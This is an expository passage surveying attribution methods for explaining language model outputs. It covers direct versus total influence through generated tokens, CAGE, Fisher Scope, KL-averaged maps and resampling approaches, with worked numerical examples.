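In an example from Nguyen, a model has to translate "The dog is black." into French and writes "Le chien est noir". One might ask whether "dog" had any influence on "noir", the French word for "black". It should have some, because French adjectives agree with their nouns. If the sentence had been about a cow, the model would have written "La vache est noire", with a feminine ending. With invented numbers, and treating each word as one token:

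| Sentence in the prompt | Words before the adjective | p("noir") |
|---|---|---|
| The dog is black. | Le chien est | 0.90 |
| The cow is black. | Le chien est (kept from the original) | 0.85 |
| The cow is black. | La vache est (what the model now writes) | 0.01 |

The *direct influence* of "dog" is its effect when the generated prefix, "Le chien est", is held fixed. It is a fall in log-probability of ln(0.90/0.85), or 0.06. The *total influence* also includes the effect through the words generated earlier, and is ln(0.90/0.01), or 4.5. A teacher-forced map of "noir" would show "dog" as almost irrelevant.

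In general, the probability that token *v* appears at position *t* is an average over everything the model might write first:

$$p(Y_t = v \mid x) = \sum_{y_{<t}} p(y_{<t} \mid x)\; p(v \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Direct influence concerns only the last factor, for one prefix. Total influence also includes how the prompt changes the probabilities of the prefixes. A long text has too many possible prefixes to sum over, so an analyst would have to sample many completions for each version of the prompt. Even then, the comparison may be awkward, because a different prompt can lead to a text whose fourth word isn't an adjective.

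The problem is smaller for a map of the whole completion. Replacing "dog" with "cow" makes "chien" much less likely, and that drop counts in the sum, so "dog" still gets a high score. The sum fully measures how the prompt affects the probability of that exact text. But people often care most about one part of a completion, such as the answer at the end of a long calculation. A map of the answer alone, with everything before it held fixed, can miss the prompt words that shaped the calculation.

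### The Attribution Contract

Nguyen argues that attribution scores for a generative model have no fixed meaning until someone specifies what they explain. He calls the specification an Attribution Contract. It has five elements, whose initials spell SCOPE:

- the **score**, such as a logit or a log-probability, a choice that can change the ranking of the prompt tokens;
- the **conditioning**, meaning whatever stays fixed;
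- the **output** to be explained;
- the **process** by which the model generates text;
- the **eligible features**, meaning the parts of the input that can receive credit.

A fixed token is still part of the model's input, but the attribution method doesn't perturb it or, in the case of Integrated Gradients, move it along the path from the baseline.

For ordinary language models, Nguyen describes three contracts, which he illustrates with the French translation:

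| Setting | Output | Eligible features | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local next-token | "noir" | The prompt and "Le chien est" | Nothing |
| Prompt-conditioned | "noir" | The prompt | "Le chien est" |
| Span-level prompt | "Le chien est noir" | The prompt | The whole span |

In his illustration, the local next-token map gives most of the credit to "Le chien est", because a French sentence that starts this way is likely to continue with an adjective. The prompt-conditioned map gives most of it to "black". Neither map is wrong, although both explain the same word with the same method.

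When AtMan explains a model's own completion, the explanation fits the span-level setting. Its map for a single word of a completion is prompt-conditioned, because the completion's earlier words are present but get no scores. Nguyen lists Captum among the tools that typically use the local next-token setting, but the map in the Captum tutorial was also prompt-conditioned, because only the prompt's tokens received scores. This mismatch is a good argument for Nguyen's proposal, since even a specialist can misclassify a widely used tool when its documentation doesn't list the eligible features.

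None of the three settings captures the route from "dog" through "chien" to "noir". The local next-token map can attribute "noir" to "chien" but doesn't trace any of that attribution back to "dog", and the prompt-conditioned map leaves "chien" out. Nguyen acknowledges that his list isn't exhaustive and that the framework doesn't determine which contract to choose. That choice depends on what the explanation is for.

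### The self-attribution fallacy

Counting the model's earlier tokens in the wrong way can lead to the wrong repair. Nguyen describes a practitioner whose model has put an invented fact into a summary. The practitioner computes an attribution map for the invented word, using the source document and the unfinished summary as the input. The map attributes the word mostly to the words just before it and little to the source document. The practitioner concludes that the model's own text caused the error and that the document had nothing to do with it.

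The map doesn't support this conclusion. It shows which tokens helped the model predict the next one, and the preceding words of a summary nearly always help. Nguyen uses the term *self-attribution fallacy* for treating credit given to the model's own tokens as an answer to a question about the prompt. Here, the practitioner might try to change how the model generates text when the real problem is a misleading passage in the document.

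Nguyen recommends computing a different map, in which only the source document can receive credit, the summary up to the invented text stays fixed, and the target is the invented text. This is better, but it can still miss the cause if the error began earlier than the practitioner thinks. Suppose the document says that a company opened a factory in Georgia, meaning the American state, and the summary says, "Expanding into the Caucasus, the company opened a factory near Tbilisi," which is the capital of the country of Georgia. If the practitioner chooses "Tbilisi" as the target and fixes the words before it, "Caucasus" already makes the city quite predictable, so "Georgia" in the document may get a low score. Starting the target at "the Caucasus" would probably reveal the confusion. The practitioner has to find where the error starts, or use a method that follows influence back through the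 summary.

### How much credit the completion receives

Nguyen measured how much credit goes to the model's own tokens when they are eligible. He gave OLMoE-1B-7B, an open model, 120 questions from a public dataset called Natural Questions and let it write answers of up to 16 tokens with greedy decoding. He then used Integrated Gradients to explain the logit of each generated token. Ignoring the signs of the scores, the credit was divided as follows:

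| Part of the input | Share of the credit |
|---|---|
| Formatting tokens of the chat template | 36% |
| The answer so far | 29% |
| The question | 25% |
| The system prompt (general instructions to the model) | 10% |

Much of the template's share went to the token that marks the start of the text, which acts as an attention sink. The model's own words get about 45% of the credit that doesn't go to the template.

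Nguyen then kept the answer so far fixed and computed the scores again for the prompt alone. The new ranking of the prompt tokens had a correlation of only 0.63 with the old one, and on average the two rankings shared just over half of their top five tokens. Hiding the scores of the generated words in a local next-token map therefore gives a different result from fixing those words from the start. One reason is the path that Integrated Gradients follows. In the local setting, the prompt and the answer fade in together from all-zero embeddings, whereas in the prompt-conditioned setting the answer is fully present throughout.

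The exact figures probably won't carry over to other uses. The answers were very short, and the experiment, like Nguyen's comparison of scores, used only one attribution method and one model and may be affected by numerical error.

Cho, Roh and Kim (2026), in *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms*, show that the model's own earlier tokens receive a larger share of the credit as an answer gets longer. They had Qwen3-4B answer questions and traced each generated token back to features inside the model at particular positions in the text. At the start of an answer, most of the credit went to positions in the prompt. The generated text's share grew steadily, matched the prompt's at around the 25th token, and reached about 55% by the 30th.

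The measurement covers only five continuations for each of 40 prompts, with at most 32 positions per continuation. The prompts were short questions, so after 25 tokens the model had often written as much as it had been given. With a ten-page document as the prompt, the crossover could come much later. The prompt's influence also declined slowly in absolute terms. In a separate analysis that looked only at the prompt, the total size of its scores at the last positions was still more than half of its peak.

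The direct influence of a prompt seems to fade considerably over longer stretches of text. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (Xiang, 2026) compared pairs of prompts that differed in a single word, in phrasing, in language or in topic. Both prompts in a pair were followed by the same Wikipedia passage, so any difference between the model's internal vectors along the passage had to come from the prompts. In trained models, beyond the first layers, this difference shrank roughly in proportion to *t*<sup>−α</sup> after *t* tokens, with α between about 0.55 and 0.7. At that rate, the difference after 1,024 tokens would be 5% to 10% of the difference after 16.

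The passages were unrelated to the prompts, so a model's own answer, which stays on the subject of the question, may preserve more of the difference. But the general pattern makes sense. If a user asks for an answer in French, the instruction may have almost no direct influence on the 500th token, because the 499 French tokens before it already make the language obvious. Its total influence could still be very large, since without it the whole answer might have been in English. Xiang likewise expects that in free generation, a prompt affects later tokens mainly through the text the model has already produced.

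Xiang's experiment also shows that fixing the prefix holds only its words constant. The vectors that the model computes at those positions still depend on the prompt and can affect later positions through attention. Xiang calls this route *relay* and distinguishes it from a later position attending to the prompt itself. A teacher-forced map combines the two. "Direct influence" therefore means influence that doesn't depend on changing the generated words, though some of it still passes through their positions.

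### CAGE

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, estimate total influence without generating any new text. Their method, CAGE, starts from an ordinary attribution method, such as perturbation or Integrated Gradients, and works as follows:

1. For every generated token, compute a score for each token before it, including the ones the model wrote.
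2. Replace negative scores with zero, and divide the rest by their sum, so that the scores for each generated token add up to one.
3. To explain a generated token, follow every route from the prompt to that token, multiply the scores along each route, and add up the results.

The scores from step 2 form a matrix *A*, with a row for each token that receives influence and a column for each token that exerts it. The prompt's rows contain only zeros, because nothing in this calculation influences the prompt. Take an invented prompt of two tokens, p1 and p2, and a completion of two tokens, g1 and g2. The model draws 0.9 of g1 from p1 and 0.1 from p2. It draws 0.1 of g2 from p1, 0.3 from p2 and 0.6 from g1. In the order p1, p2, g1, g2, the matrix is

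$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.9 & 0.1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.1 & 0.3 & 0.6 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying *A* by itself gives the influence along routes of two steps, *A*<sup>3</sup> gives routes of three steps, and so on. The total influence is the sum of all of them:

$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = A(I - A)^{-1}.$$

The sum always ends, because influence only runs forward and no route can have more steps than there are tokens. In this example it ends after *A*<sup>2</sup>. For g2, it gives:

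| Prompt token | Direct influence | Through g1 | Total influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| p1 | 0.10 | 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 | 0.64 |
| p2 | 0.30 | 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 | 0.36 |

p2 has three times as much direct influence as p1, but p1 ranks first in total influence because the model relied on it for g1 and then relied on g1 for g2. The totals add up to one because all of g1's credit for g2 goes back to the prompt.

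To explain several generated tokens, CAGE adds up their rows of *Y*. For the whole completion in the example, p1 gets 0.9 + 0.64 = 1.54 and p2 gets 0.1 + 0.36 = 0.46. Adding up only the direct influences gives 1.0 and 0.4, so p1 has the larger total either way. Walker and Ewetz object that summing direct influences treats all generated tokens as equally important. Their objection is reasonable if the aim is to show how one step of an argument led to the next. But if the aim is to explain the probability of the exact text, the direct effects on the loss already add up to the whole change, and CAGE would count the influence of p1 on g1 once for g1 and again for g2. CAGE is therefore more useful for explaining a conclusion than a whole completion.

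### How well CAGE works

Walker and Ewetz applied CAGE to five attribution methods and compared each with its direct version, which ignores the influence of generated tokens. They used four Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and scored sentences rather than single tokens.

One experiment used arithmetic word problems of at least three sentences, with the words "Unrelated sentence." inserted between the real sentences. The models reasoned to an answer, and the attribution methods had to explain the final sentence. A method's coverage was the fraction of real sentences that received between half and one and a half times an equal share of the credit. CAGE had better coverage in 17 of 20 combinations of model and method, with an average improvement of 40%.

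The improvement behind that average varies widely by method. The published scores imply an average improvement of about 87% for ordinary perturbation and ReAGent, a variant that replaces text with another model's predictions. For the other three methods, the average is about 9%, and all three of CAGE's losses occur with these methods. The best combination reached a coverage of only 0.635. The measure also assumes that a model uses every sentence of a problem about equally, which may not be true. If one sentence introduces a character and another gives the price of apples, a faithful map could be very uneven.

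The other experiments didn't depend on such an assumption. Walker and Ewetz removed the prompt sentences one at a time, starting with the highest-scoring, and measured how quickly the probability of the original output fell. Besides the word problems, they used questions that require combining several facts from a long text, and a task in which the model had to list some of the facts in its prompt. CAGE did better than the direct version in all 120 comparisons, by an average of 16% on the word problems and 11% on the other two tasks.

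Such a consistent result is unlikely to be an accident, though some of the improvements were tiny, such as a change in score from 0.185 to 0.184. The results also depend on what counts as the output. If the test measures the probability of the whole response, removing a sentence that the model needed for an early step lowers the score at that step, which favors a map of the final answer that traces influence through early steps. If the test measures only the final answer and fixes the reasoning before it, the removed sentence can affect the answer only directly, and CAGE's success would be more surprising. Walker and Ewetz describe the quantity only as the probability of the original output. They also left out methods that fit a surrogate model, such as ContextCite, so their results don't show which approach is better.

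### What CAGE assumes

The multiplication in step 3 assumes that influence flows through a generated token in proportion to its scores. Walker and Ewetz present this as a simplification that other attribution methods also make, and don't claim that it describes what happens inside the network. The assumption can fail when a word affects a later word for a different reason from the one that made the model write it.

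In the French translation, "dog" accounts for nearly all of "chien", and "chien" matters to "noir" because it is masculine. CAGE would therefore give "dog" a substantial share of the credit for "noir". If the prompt had mentioned a cat, the model would still have used "noir", writing "Le chat est noir", because "chat" is masculine too. Replacing "dog" with "cow" would change the adjective to "noire", because "vache" is feminine. CAGE gives "dog" the same score whichever replacement we have in mind, unless the underlying attribution method happens to use one that reveals the difference.

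Setting negative scores to zero loses information that a direct map would show. In Aleph Alpha's example, "French" counted against the answer "pizza", but in CAGE the word would look irrelevant. Walker and Ewetz discard negative scores because multiplying them along a route makes the signs flip, so large positive and negative amounts can cancel out.

Making the scores for each token add up to one can also exaggerate weak influences. Suppose a model writes "Italy" from general knowledge and nothing in the prompt has much effect on it. Normalization still scales up the few weak influences until they account for the whole word, and CAGE passes them on as if they were strong.

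Walker and Ewetz tested whether these two restrictions are necessary by removing them, using 100 inputs, two Qwen 3 models and two attribution methods. They conclude that relaxing either one consistently makes the results worse. Their figures support this for perturbation. On the 8-billion-parameter model, removing the scaling worsened the score from 0.186 to 0.212 (lower is better). But for a method that combines attention with Integrated Gradients, removing the scaling slightly improved the score on that model, from 0.351 to 0.346, and made no difference on a 14-billion-parameter model. The restrictions may therefore be a sensible default for perturbation scores but not essential in general.

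### Longer chains

Tracing influence through generated tokens should matter most when a model reasons at length before answering. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, extend the idea to models that reason about images. Their method, VTRACE, starts from a matrix *W* of direct influences, built from attention, and adds up all routes with the formula

$$R = (I - \gamma W)^{-1} - I = \gamma W (I - \gamma W)^{-1}.$$

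This is CAGE's formula with γ*W* in place of *A*. The number γ controls how much weight long routes get. *W* is scaled so that its largest entry is about one, rather than so that each token's scores add up to one.

In one example, the evidence for the answer is a police officer's cap, and the model mentions words such as "wearing" and "badge" before it answers. The cap ranks 164th of the image's 176 patches by direct influence on the answer. Counting only the strongest route through the reasoning raises it to 51st, and adding up all the routes raises it to 2nd. The researchers chose this example to illustrate their method, so it doesn't show how often direct influence ranks the evidence this low. VTRACE did better on average than seven other methods in tests that removed or restored parts of the input, but it also rebalances the scores of images and text, so some of the improvement may come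 from that.

In a long conversation, the relevant units are whole messages. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) describes an airline's AI agent that tells a customer, "your travel insurance will provide a full refund." A direct method gives the highest score to the message just before, which confirms that the booking was cancelled but doesn't mention insurance. The claim rests on an earlier message in which the agent worked out that the customer was eligible, which relied on the customer's account of a health problem and a database record. Tang and colleagues use the term *provenance collapse* for this failure, in which the direct method stops at recent output from the model or its tools and misses the original source.

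Their remedy, Tokengeist, doesn't need a matrix. It finds the messages that most influenced the claim. If the model wrote any of these, Tokengeist explains them in the same way, and continues until it reaches messages from the user or the system. When it reaches a database search result, it explains the request that triggered the search. Across four open models, this raised the share of original sources found from 11–38% to 82–94%.

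The method is much better at identifying which messages contain the information behind a claim, but a model could in principle have ignored that information. Other language models wrote the reference answers, and people checked a sample. In half of the benchmark's sources, GPT-4.1 wrote the agent's messages but a different model supplied the attribution scores, so the scores show where the other model would get the information, not what drove GPT-4.1. After the first step, Tokengeist explains whole messages, so it may trace sources for parts of a message that the claim didn't depend on.

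### Diffusion language models

A masked diffusion language model starts with a row of blanks and fills in some of them at each step until the text is complete, rather than writing from left to right. It has no next token and no prefix, but the main difficulty remains, because the tokens filled in at one step are part of the input at the next. For a model that completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris", Nguyen suggests explaining what produced a particular half-finished text, which step committed the model to "Paris", or which words of the prompt led to the final answer. The score of the final text doesn't split naturally into a sum over steps, so the analyst has to measure a step's importance by disturbing it and seeing how much the probability of the result changes.

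*Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (Aswal and Hudelot, 2026) applies Integrated Gradients separately at each step and layer. The target can be a fixed string or the tokens the model has filled in so far, in which case it changes during generation. The baseline replaces the prompt with blanks but keeps the filled-in tokens. As with teacher forcing, the scores therefore leave out the prompt's influence on which tokens the model chose at earlier steps.

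In one of their experiments, a model filled in the third sentence of a five-sentence story. It drew on the sentences before and after the gap, but more on those before. An ordinary language model could have used the later sentences only if they were in its prompt. The model in the experiment was small, with 355 million parameters, and its sentences shared few words with the originals, so the pattern may be different in a model that does the task well.

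Masked diffusion models offer a better baseline for Integrated Gradients than ordinary language models do. The all-zero baseline is unlike any input an ordinary language model is trained on, but a masked diffusion model has learned to treat a blank as missing information. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) therefore uses the embedding of the blank as its baseline.

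## Can one completion stand for everything the model might have said?

AtMan, CAGE and VTRACE all explain a text that the model has already written. With sampling, the same prompt can produce a different text next time, and that text can have a different attribution map. Greedy decoding always produces the same text, but the model still assigns some probability to many others.

Explaining one completion is enough for a reader who wants to know why the model wrote that text. The AtMan paper suggests reading the completion's map as the model's "general focus", which is harder to justify because a general focus should also cover the other replies the model might have given.

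### Two completions, two maps

Suppose a user writes "Suggest one pet for my small flat", and the model has only two possible replies. In this invented example, suppressing "small" changes their probabilities as follows:

| Completion | Normal probability | Probability with "small" suppressed | Score of "small" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A cat" | 0.6 | 0.3 | +0.69 |
| "A dog" | 0.4 | 0.7 | −0.56 |

The map shows that "small" supported the reply if the model writes "A cat", and that it counted against the reply if the model writes "A dog". Both maps are correct. Someone who samples one completion has a 60% chance of seeing the first map and a 40% chance of seeing the second, but with greedy decoding they will always see the first.

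To describe how "small" affects the replies in general, one can average the two scores, weighted by how often the model gives each reply. The result is 0.6 × 0.69 − 0.4 × 0.56 = 0.19.

### What the average measures

This average equals the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard quantity in information theory. The AtMan paper doesn't derive this, but it follows directly from the paper's definition of a score.

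Let *P*(*y*) be the probability that the normal model gives to completion *y*, and let *Q*<sub>*i*</sub>(*y*) be its probability when token *i* is suppressed. The KL divergence from *P* to *Q*<sub>*i*</sub> is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q_i) = \sum_y P(y)\,\ln\frac{P(y)}{Q_i(y)}.$$

It is zero if the two distributions are identical, and it grows as suppression makes the normal model's usual completions less likely.

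The score of token *i* for one completion is the rise in loss, which is −ln *Q*<sub>*i*</sub>(*y*) + ln *P*(*y*). If the completions come from the normal model, the average score is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim P}\big[I_i(y)\big] = \sum_y P(y)\big[\ln P(y) - \ln Q_i(y)\big] = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q_i).$$

This gives "general focus" an exact meaning for a single prompt. Each score in the averaged map measures how much suppressing a token changes the whole distribution of replies to that prompt, so other prompts would need their own maps.

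A KL divergence is never negative, so no token can have a negative score in the averaged map. In the example, "small" makes "A dog" less likely only because it makes "A cat" more likely. An averaged map therefore shows which tokens matter but not which replies they make more likely.

The map of one sampled completion is an unbiased estimate of the averaged map: it is right on average over many draws. But it can be very noisy. In the example, the standard deviation of a single score is 0.61, more than three times the true value of 0.19. Averaging about 1,000 completions would reduce the typical error to a tenth of the true value.

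The greedy map is a biased estimate of the average. It gives "small" a score of 0.69 every time, more than three times the average, so repeating the calculation doesn't reduce the error.

The result requires the summed loss, because dividing each completion's loss by its own length would give short and long completions different weights. It also requires complete texts, including the end-of-sequence token. If the analyst cuts every completion to the same length, the average is the KL divergence between the distributions of the shortened texts.

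Finally, the model must sample at temperature 1. Temperature divides the logits before the softmax, so a value below 1 makes likely tokens even more likely. At a temperature of 0.7, the model would write "A cat" 64% of the time, and the average score of "small" would be 0.24 instead of 0.19. The analyst can correct for this by calculating the losses at the same temperature, which gives the KL divergence between the two adjusted distributions. Some systems discard unlikely tokens before sampling. If suppression pushes a token below the cutoff, a text that the normal system can write gets a probability of zero, and the KL divergence is infinite.

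### Context length probing

Averaging over completions takes many samples, but a single run of the model gives the probability of every possible next token. Some methods use all of these probabilities as the target. *Black-box language model explanation by context length probing* (Cífka and Liutkus, 2022) compares the model's prediction from a full text with its predictions from shortened versions that keep only the last few tokens.

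If the full text is *x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x*<sub>*n*</sub>, the loss from starting at token *m* is

$$D_m = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(\cdot \mid x_1, \ldots, x_n)\;\|\;p(\cdot \mid x_m, \ldots, x_n)\,\big],$$

and the score of token *m* is *D*<sub>*m*+1</sub> − *D*<sub>*m*</sub>. In other words, the score shows how much closer the prediction gets to the full-text prediction when the context grows by that one token. In a passage from a Harry Potter novel, an owl swoops through a dining room window, and a guest later says that his wife is mortally afraid of "birds". Adding "owl" and "swoop" to the context brings large improvements in the prediction at "birds".

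Cífka and Liutkus chose KL divergence because the loss depends only on the word that actually comes next, even when others are plausible. But they suggest that a measure based on the generated token, such as its loss, may be better for explaining text sampled from a model. The choice depends on whether the analyst wants to explain the word the model wrote or the range of words it could have written.

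A token scores high when it adds something that the text *after* it doesn't already provide. If the passage mentioned the owl twice, the second mention would probably get most of the credit. Unlike the KL divergence, the score can be negative, because adding a token can temporarily move the prediction away from the one based on the full text.

The researchers tested three models, the largest with 6.1 billion parameters, on eight English documents totaling about 20,700 tokens. Most of the improvement in prediction came from the nearest 8 to 256 tokens. Names were an exception, because predictions of them kept improving as the context grew. They were the hardest words to predict from a short context, but with more than about 160 tokens they became easier to predict than ordinary nouns. This makes sense, since a text often introduces a person long before mentioning them again.

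### Similar words and optimal transport

KL divergence treats all tokens as equally different. In the earlier example about a film review, replacing "formally" with "casually" mainly moved probability from "Yes" to "Yeah", while replacing "wonderful" with "bearable" moved it to "No". By KL divergence, the instruction about style matters twice as much as the review:

| Word replaced | KL divergence | Optimal transport cost |
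|---|---|---|
| "formally" | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| "wonderful" | 0.25 | 0.35 |

Optimal transport reverses the order. It measures the difference between two distributions as the smallest possible total of probability moved times distance when turning one into the other, where the distance between two tokens depends on how different they are. In the table, the assumed distance is 0.1 between "Yes" and "Yeah" and 1 between either of them and "No". Replacing "formally" moves 0.4 of the probability a distance of 0.1, for a total of 0.04, while replacing "wonderful" moves 0.35 a distance of 1, for a total of 0.35.

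In *GiLOT*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) use optimal transport to measure how a language model's output distribution changes when each input token is absent, taking the similarity between tokens into account. They report that their method beat existing ones on several measures of faithfulness, using Llama models and versions fine-tuned from them. Its scores still depend on how it measures the distance between tokens. If it treated "cat" and "dog" as similar because both are pets, it would give "small" a low score in the example about the flat.

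Li and colleagues describe GiLOT as measuring the change in "all possible generated sequences", which sounds like the average over completions derived above. Nobody can list all possible sequences, so any practical method needs a shortcut. Walker and Ewetz classify GiLOT and context length probing as methods that compute scores for one generated token at a time and then add them up. If that is right, GiLOT accounts for the alternative tokens at each position but not for the different texts that would follow from them.

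### Fisher Scope and the missing gradient

Gradient methods can't use KL divergence as directly. When a small change δ is added to a token's embedding, the KL divergence from the old next-token distribution to the new one is zero at δ = 0 and never negative, so δ = 0 is a minimum and the gradient there is zero. An ordinary gradient map of the KL divergence would therefore give every token a score of zero.

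The example of the two pets shows why. Suppose a small change to the embedding of "small" raises the logit of "cat" by *s* relative to "dog". To a first approximation, the log-probability of "cat" rises by 0.4*s* and that of "dog" falls by 0.6*s*. If we weight these changes by the probabilities of the two replies, they cancel: 0.6 × 0.4*s* − 0.4 × 0.6*s* = 0.

The same thing happens with any number of completions, because their probabilities always add up to one:

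$$\sum_y P(y)\,\nabla \ln P(y) = \sum_y \nabla P(y) = \nabla 1 = 0.$$

With enough samples, averaging signed gradients over completions therefore produces a blank map rather than a map of the model's general focus. AtMan avoids this problem because its suppression is a large change, and the average effect of a large change is usually above zero.

What remains after the first-order effects cancel is a second-order effect, which grows with the square of the change. In the example, the KL divergence is about 0.12*s*², so doubling the change makes it four times as large. Liu and colleagues use this effect in Fisher Scope. With *J*<sub>*i*</sub> as the Jacobian for token *i* and *F* as the Fisher matrix introduced earlier,

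$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} J_i^{\top} F J_i\,\delta.$$

Second-order effects normally take a lot of compute because they depend on the network's second derivatives. Here the term containing those derivatives is multiplied by the gradient of the KL divergence, which is zero, so it disappears. The remaining term requires only *J*<sub>*i*</sub>, which describes first-order changes, and *F*, which the model's output probabilities determine.

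If the change has a fixed small size and a random direction, the average KL divergence is proportional to

$$\mathrm{tr}\big(J_i^{\top} F J_i\big) = \sum_k \lambda_k\,\big\lVert u_k^{\top} J_i \big\rVert^2,$$

where the *u*<sub>*k*</sub> are the eigenvectors of *F*, the independent directions in which the final vector can move, and λ<sub>*k*</sub> shows how strongly the prediction responds to each one. Fisher Scope uses only the direction with the largest λ, so it needs just one backward pass.

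Using only the first direction is a considerable simplification. In a small Llama model, that direction accounted for only about 37% of the total sensitivity on average, and the first ten for about 65%. But using 256 directions, which required 256 backward passes, improved the deletion test results only slightly. One direction therefore seems to be enough for ranking tokens in that test, though it doesn't capture most of the change in the distribution.

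Liu and colleagues apply Fisher Scope to the Dante translation mentioned earlier. When the Llama model translates "mondo", it gives a high probability to "world", and they trace this prediction to the Italian word. In a harder line, "priegoti ch'a la mente altrui mi rechi", the speaker asks someone to remind other people of him. The model's most likely next words each lead towards a different English phrasing, and Fisher Scope traces the predictions to several Italian words at once.

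### Temperature Scope

Another method in the same paper, Temperature Scope, explains how confident the model is. The logits are the product of a matrix *W* and the final vector *h*. One can separate the length of *h* from its direction *ĥ*:

$$z = W h = \lVert h \rVert\,(W \hat{h}).$$

Lengthening the vector without changing its direction spreads the logits further apart, which concentrates the distribution as lowering the temperature does. Temperature Scope gives token *i* the score ‖*ĥ*<sup>⊤</sup>*J*<sub>*i*</sub>‖, which measures how strongly the token can change the vector's length.

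Temperature Scope is useful when a model continues a series of numbers. In one example, about 20 numbers were plausible, and the correct one was 84. Explaining the logit of "84" would show what favoured that number over its neighbours, which is mostly a matter of chance. Temperature Scope instead shows what made the forecast narrow or wide. On a series from a chaotic weather model, it gave high scores to earlier stretches that resembled the most recent values, which suggests that the model continued the series by matching it to a similar earlier pattern.

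Temperature Scope covers only one aspect of the model's full distribution, although Liu and colleagues group it with Fisher Scope as a method that explains all of it. If a word in the prompt changed the odds of "cat" and "dog" from 60–40 to 40–60, the most likely reply would change but the model's confidence would not, so Temperature Scope could miss that word.

### How well the distribution methods work

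The deletion test used six Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. The researchers explained the prediction of the final word in 1,000 passages from each of two datasets. LAMBADA contains stories whose last word is hard to guess without the whole passage, and the other dataset contains German texts with English translations. The researchers removed the top 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens by replacing their embeddings with zeros.

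The table shows the average drop in the correct word's log-probability for three of the twelve model-dataset combinations. Larger drops are better. Input × gradient multiplies each embedding by the gradient of the target's logit.

| Method | Llama 3.2 3B, stories | Qwen2.5 3B, stories | Gemma 3 4B, translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.69 | 1.39 | 1.34 |
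| Input × gradient | 1.12 | 1.39 | 1.17 |
| Semantic Scope | 1.16 | 1.34 | 1.06 |
| Temperature Scope | 1.17 | 1.55 | 0.99 |
| Fisher Scope | 1.17 | 1.41 | 1.20 |

For each of the 12 combinations, Liu and colleagues compared the best of their own methods with the best of the older ones. Their best method, always Fisher Scope or Temperature Scope, was significantly better in 10 cases. One case was inconclusive, and in the other, Gemma 3 4B on translation, Integrated Gradients was better.

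The newer methods' advantage appears to be real but small. It doesn't seem to come from picking the best method for each case after seeing the results, which favours the side with more methods to pick from. Fisher Scope alone had a better average than the best older method in 11 of the 12 cases, though only by 0.02 to 0.11, and Temperature Scope alone was ahead in nine. The results also held when padding instead of zeros replaced the tokens, with one of the newer methods best or tied for best in every case.

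The paper also states that, to its authors' knowledge, no earlier method used the full next-token distribution, but context length probing did so in 2022 and GiLOT in 2024. Elsewhere the paper limits the claim to gradient-based methods, which is more defensible, although Miglani and colleagues had already suggested the entropy of the distribution as a target in 2023. The oversight also affects the experiment, which compares Fisher Scope only with methods that explain a single token and so doesn't show whether it is better than earlier methods with the same aim.

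### From one position to a whole completion

Context length probing, Fisher Scope and Temperature Scope explain the prediction at one position. They take into account every word the model might write next, but not the different texts that might follow. For example, the model may be almost certain to begin a reply with "The", so a map of that prediction would show very little about the rest of the answer.

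For KL divergence, there is an exact way to get from single positions to whole completions. The KL divergence between two distributions of completions is the sum of the KL divergences at each position, averaged over the texts that the normal model might have written so far:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q_i) = \sum_t \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t} \sim P}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\,\|\,p_{\theta_{-i}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\Big].$$

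This suggests an improvement to AtMan's map of a sampled completion. The analyst can calculate the KL divergence over the whole vocabulary at each position and add up the results, instead of recording only how suppression changes the probability of each token the model wrote. The same runs provide the probabilities this needs. The estimate remains unbiased and should usually be less noisy. In the two-pets example, where the reply depends on a single choice between "cat" and "dog", it gives 0.19 whichever reply the model writes.

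It doesn't remove all the noise, because the later positions still depend on what the model wrote first. If the reply goes on to give advice about the pet, a completion about cats doesn't show how "small" affects advice about dogs. Using a greedy completion brings back the bias for the same reason.

### Resampling the answer

Another approach is to generate many completions for each version of the prompt and compare the results. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) argue in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* that comparing one answer from before the prompt is changed with one from after is not enough, because two answers to the same prompt also differ by chance.

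The method replaces a token with one of its nearest neighbours in embedding space and samples a set of answers to both the original prompt and the changed one. It then embeds each answer and checks whether answers to different prompts are less similar than answers to the same prompt. Each token gets a score and a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the token had no effect. Because it compares embeddings, the method can treat "Targeted radiation therapy is suggested" and "We suggest targeted radiation therapy" as nearly the same answer. The method also works with services that return only text.

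In a clinical example, the method highlighted the five words with the most influence on the model's advice, but none of the five effects was statistically significant. The researchers take this as a sign that the model's advice is stable, but there may also have been too few samples to detect an effect. A map without p-values would have highlighted the same five words, and a reader could easily have concluded that the advice depended mainly on them.

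Rauba and colleagues also checked how the number of samples affects the results. They ranked words by their influence on GPT-3.5 and on GPT-4 and calculated the correlation between the two rankings for three prompts. The correlation fluctuated with few samples and settled with more. In a separate comparison of seven models on the clinical prompt, the correlation between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 was only 0.14, and the highest for any pair was 0.44. The models may depend on different words, but if most words have no detectable effect, much of each ranking could be noise.

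### Where completions diverge

Other researchers resample from points within a completion to find where it could have gone differently. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) starts with one completion and identifies the most likely alternative tokens at each position. It then samples continuations from each alternative and counts the final answers, weighted by their probabilities. Changing a single token sometimes leads to a very different outcome.

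Such forks make a single completion less reliable as a sample. When one early token decides between two answers, every later token continues from that choice, so even a very long completion contains only one sample of the decision. If each token were an independent draw, chance effects would tend to average out over hundreds of tokens.

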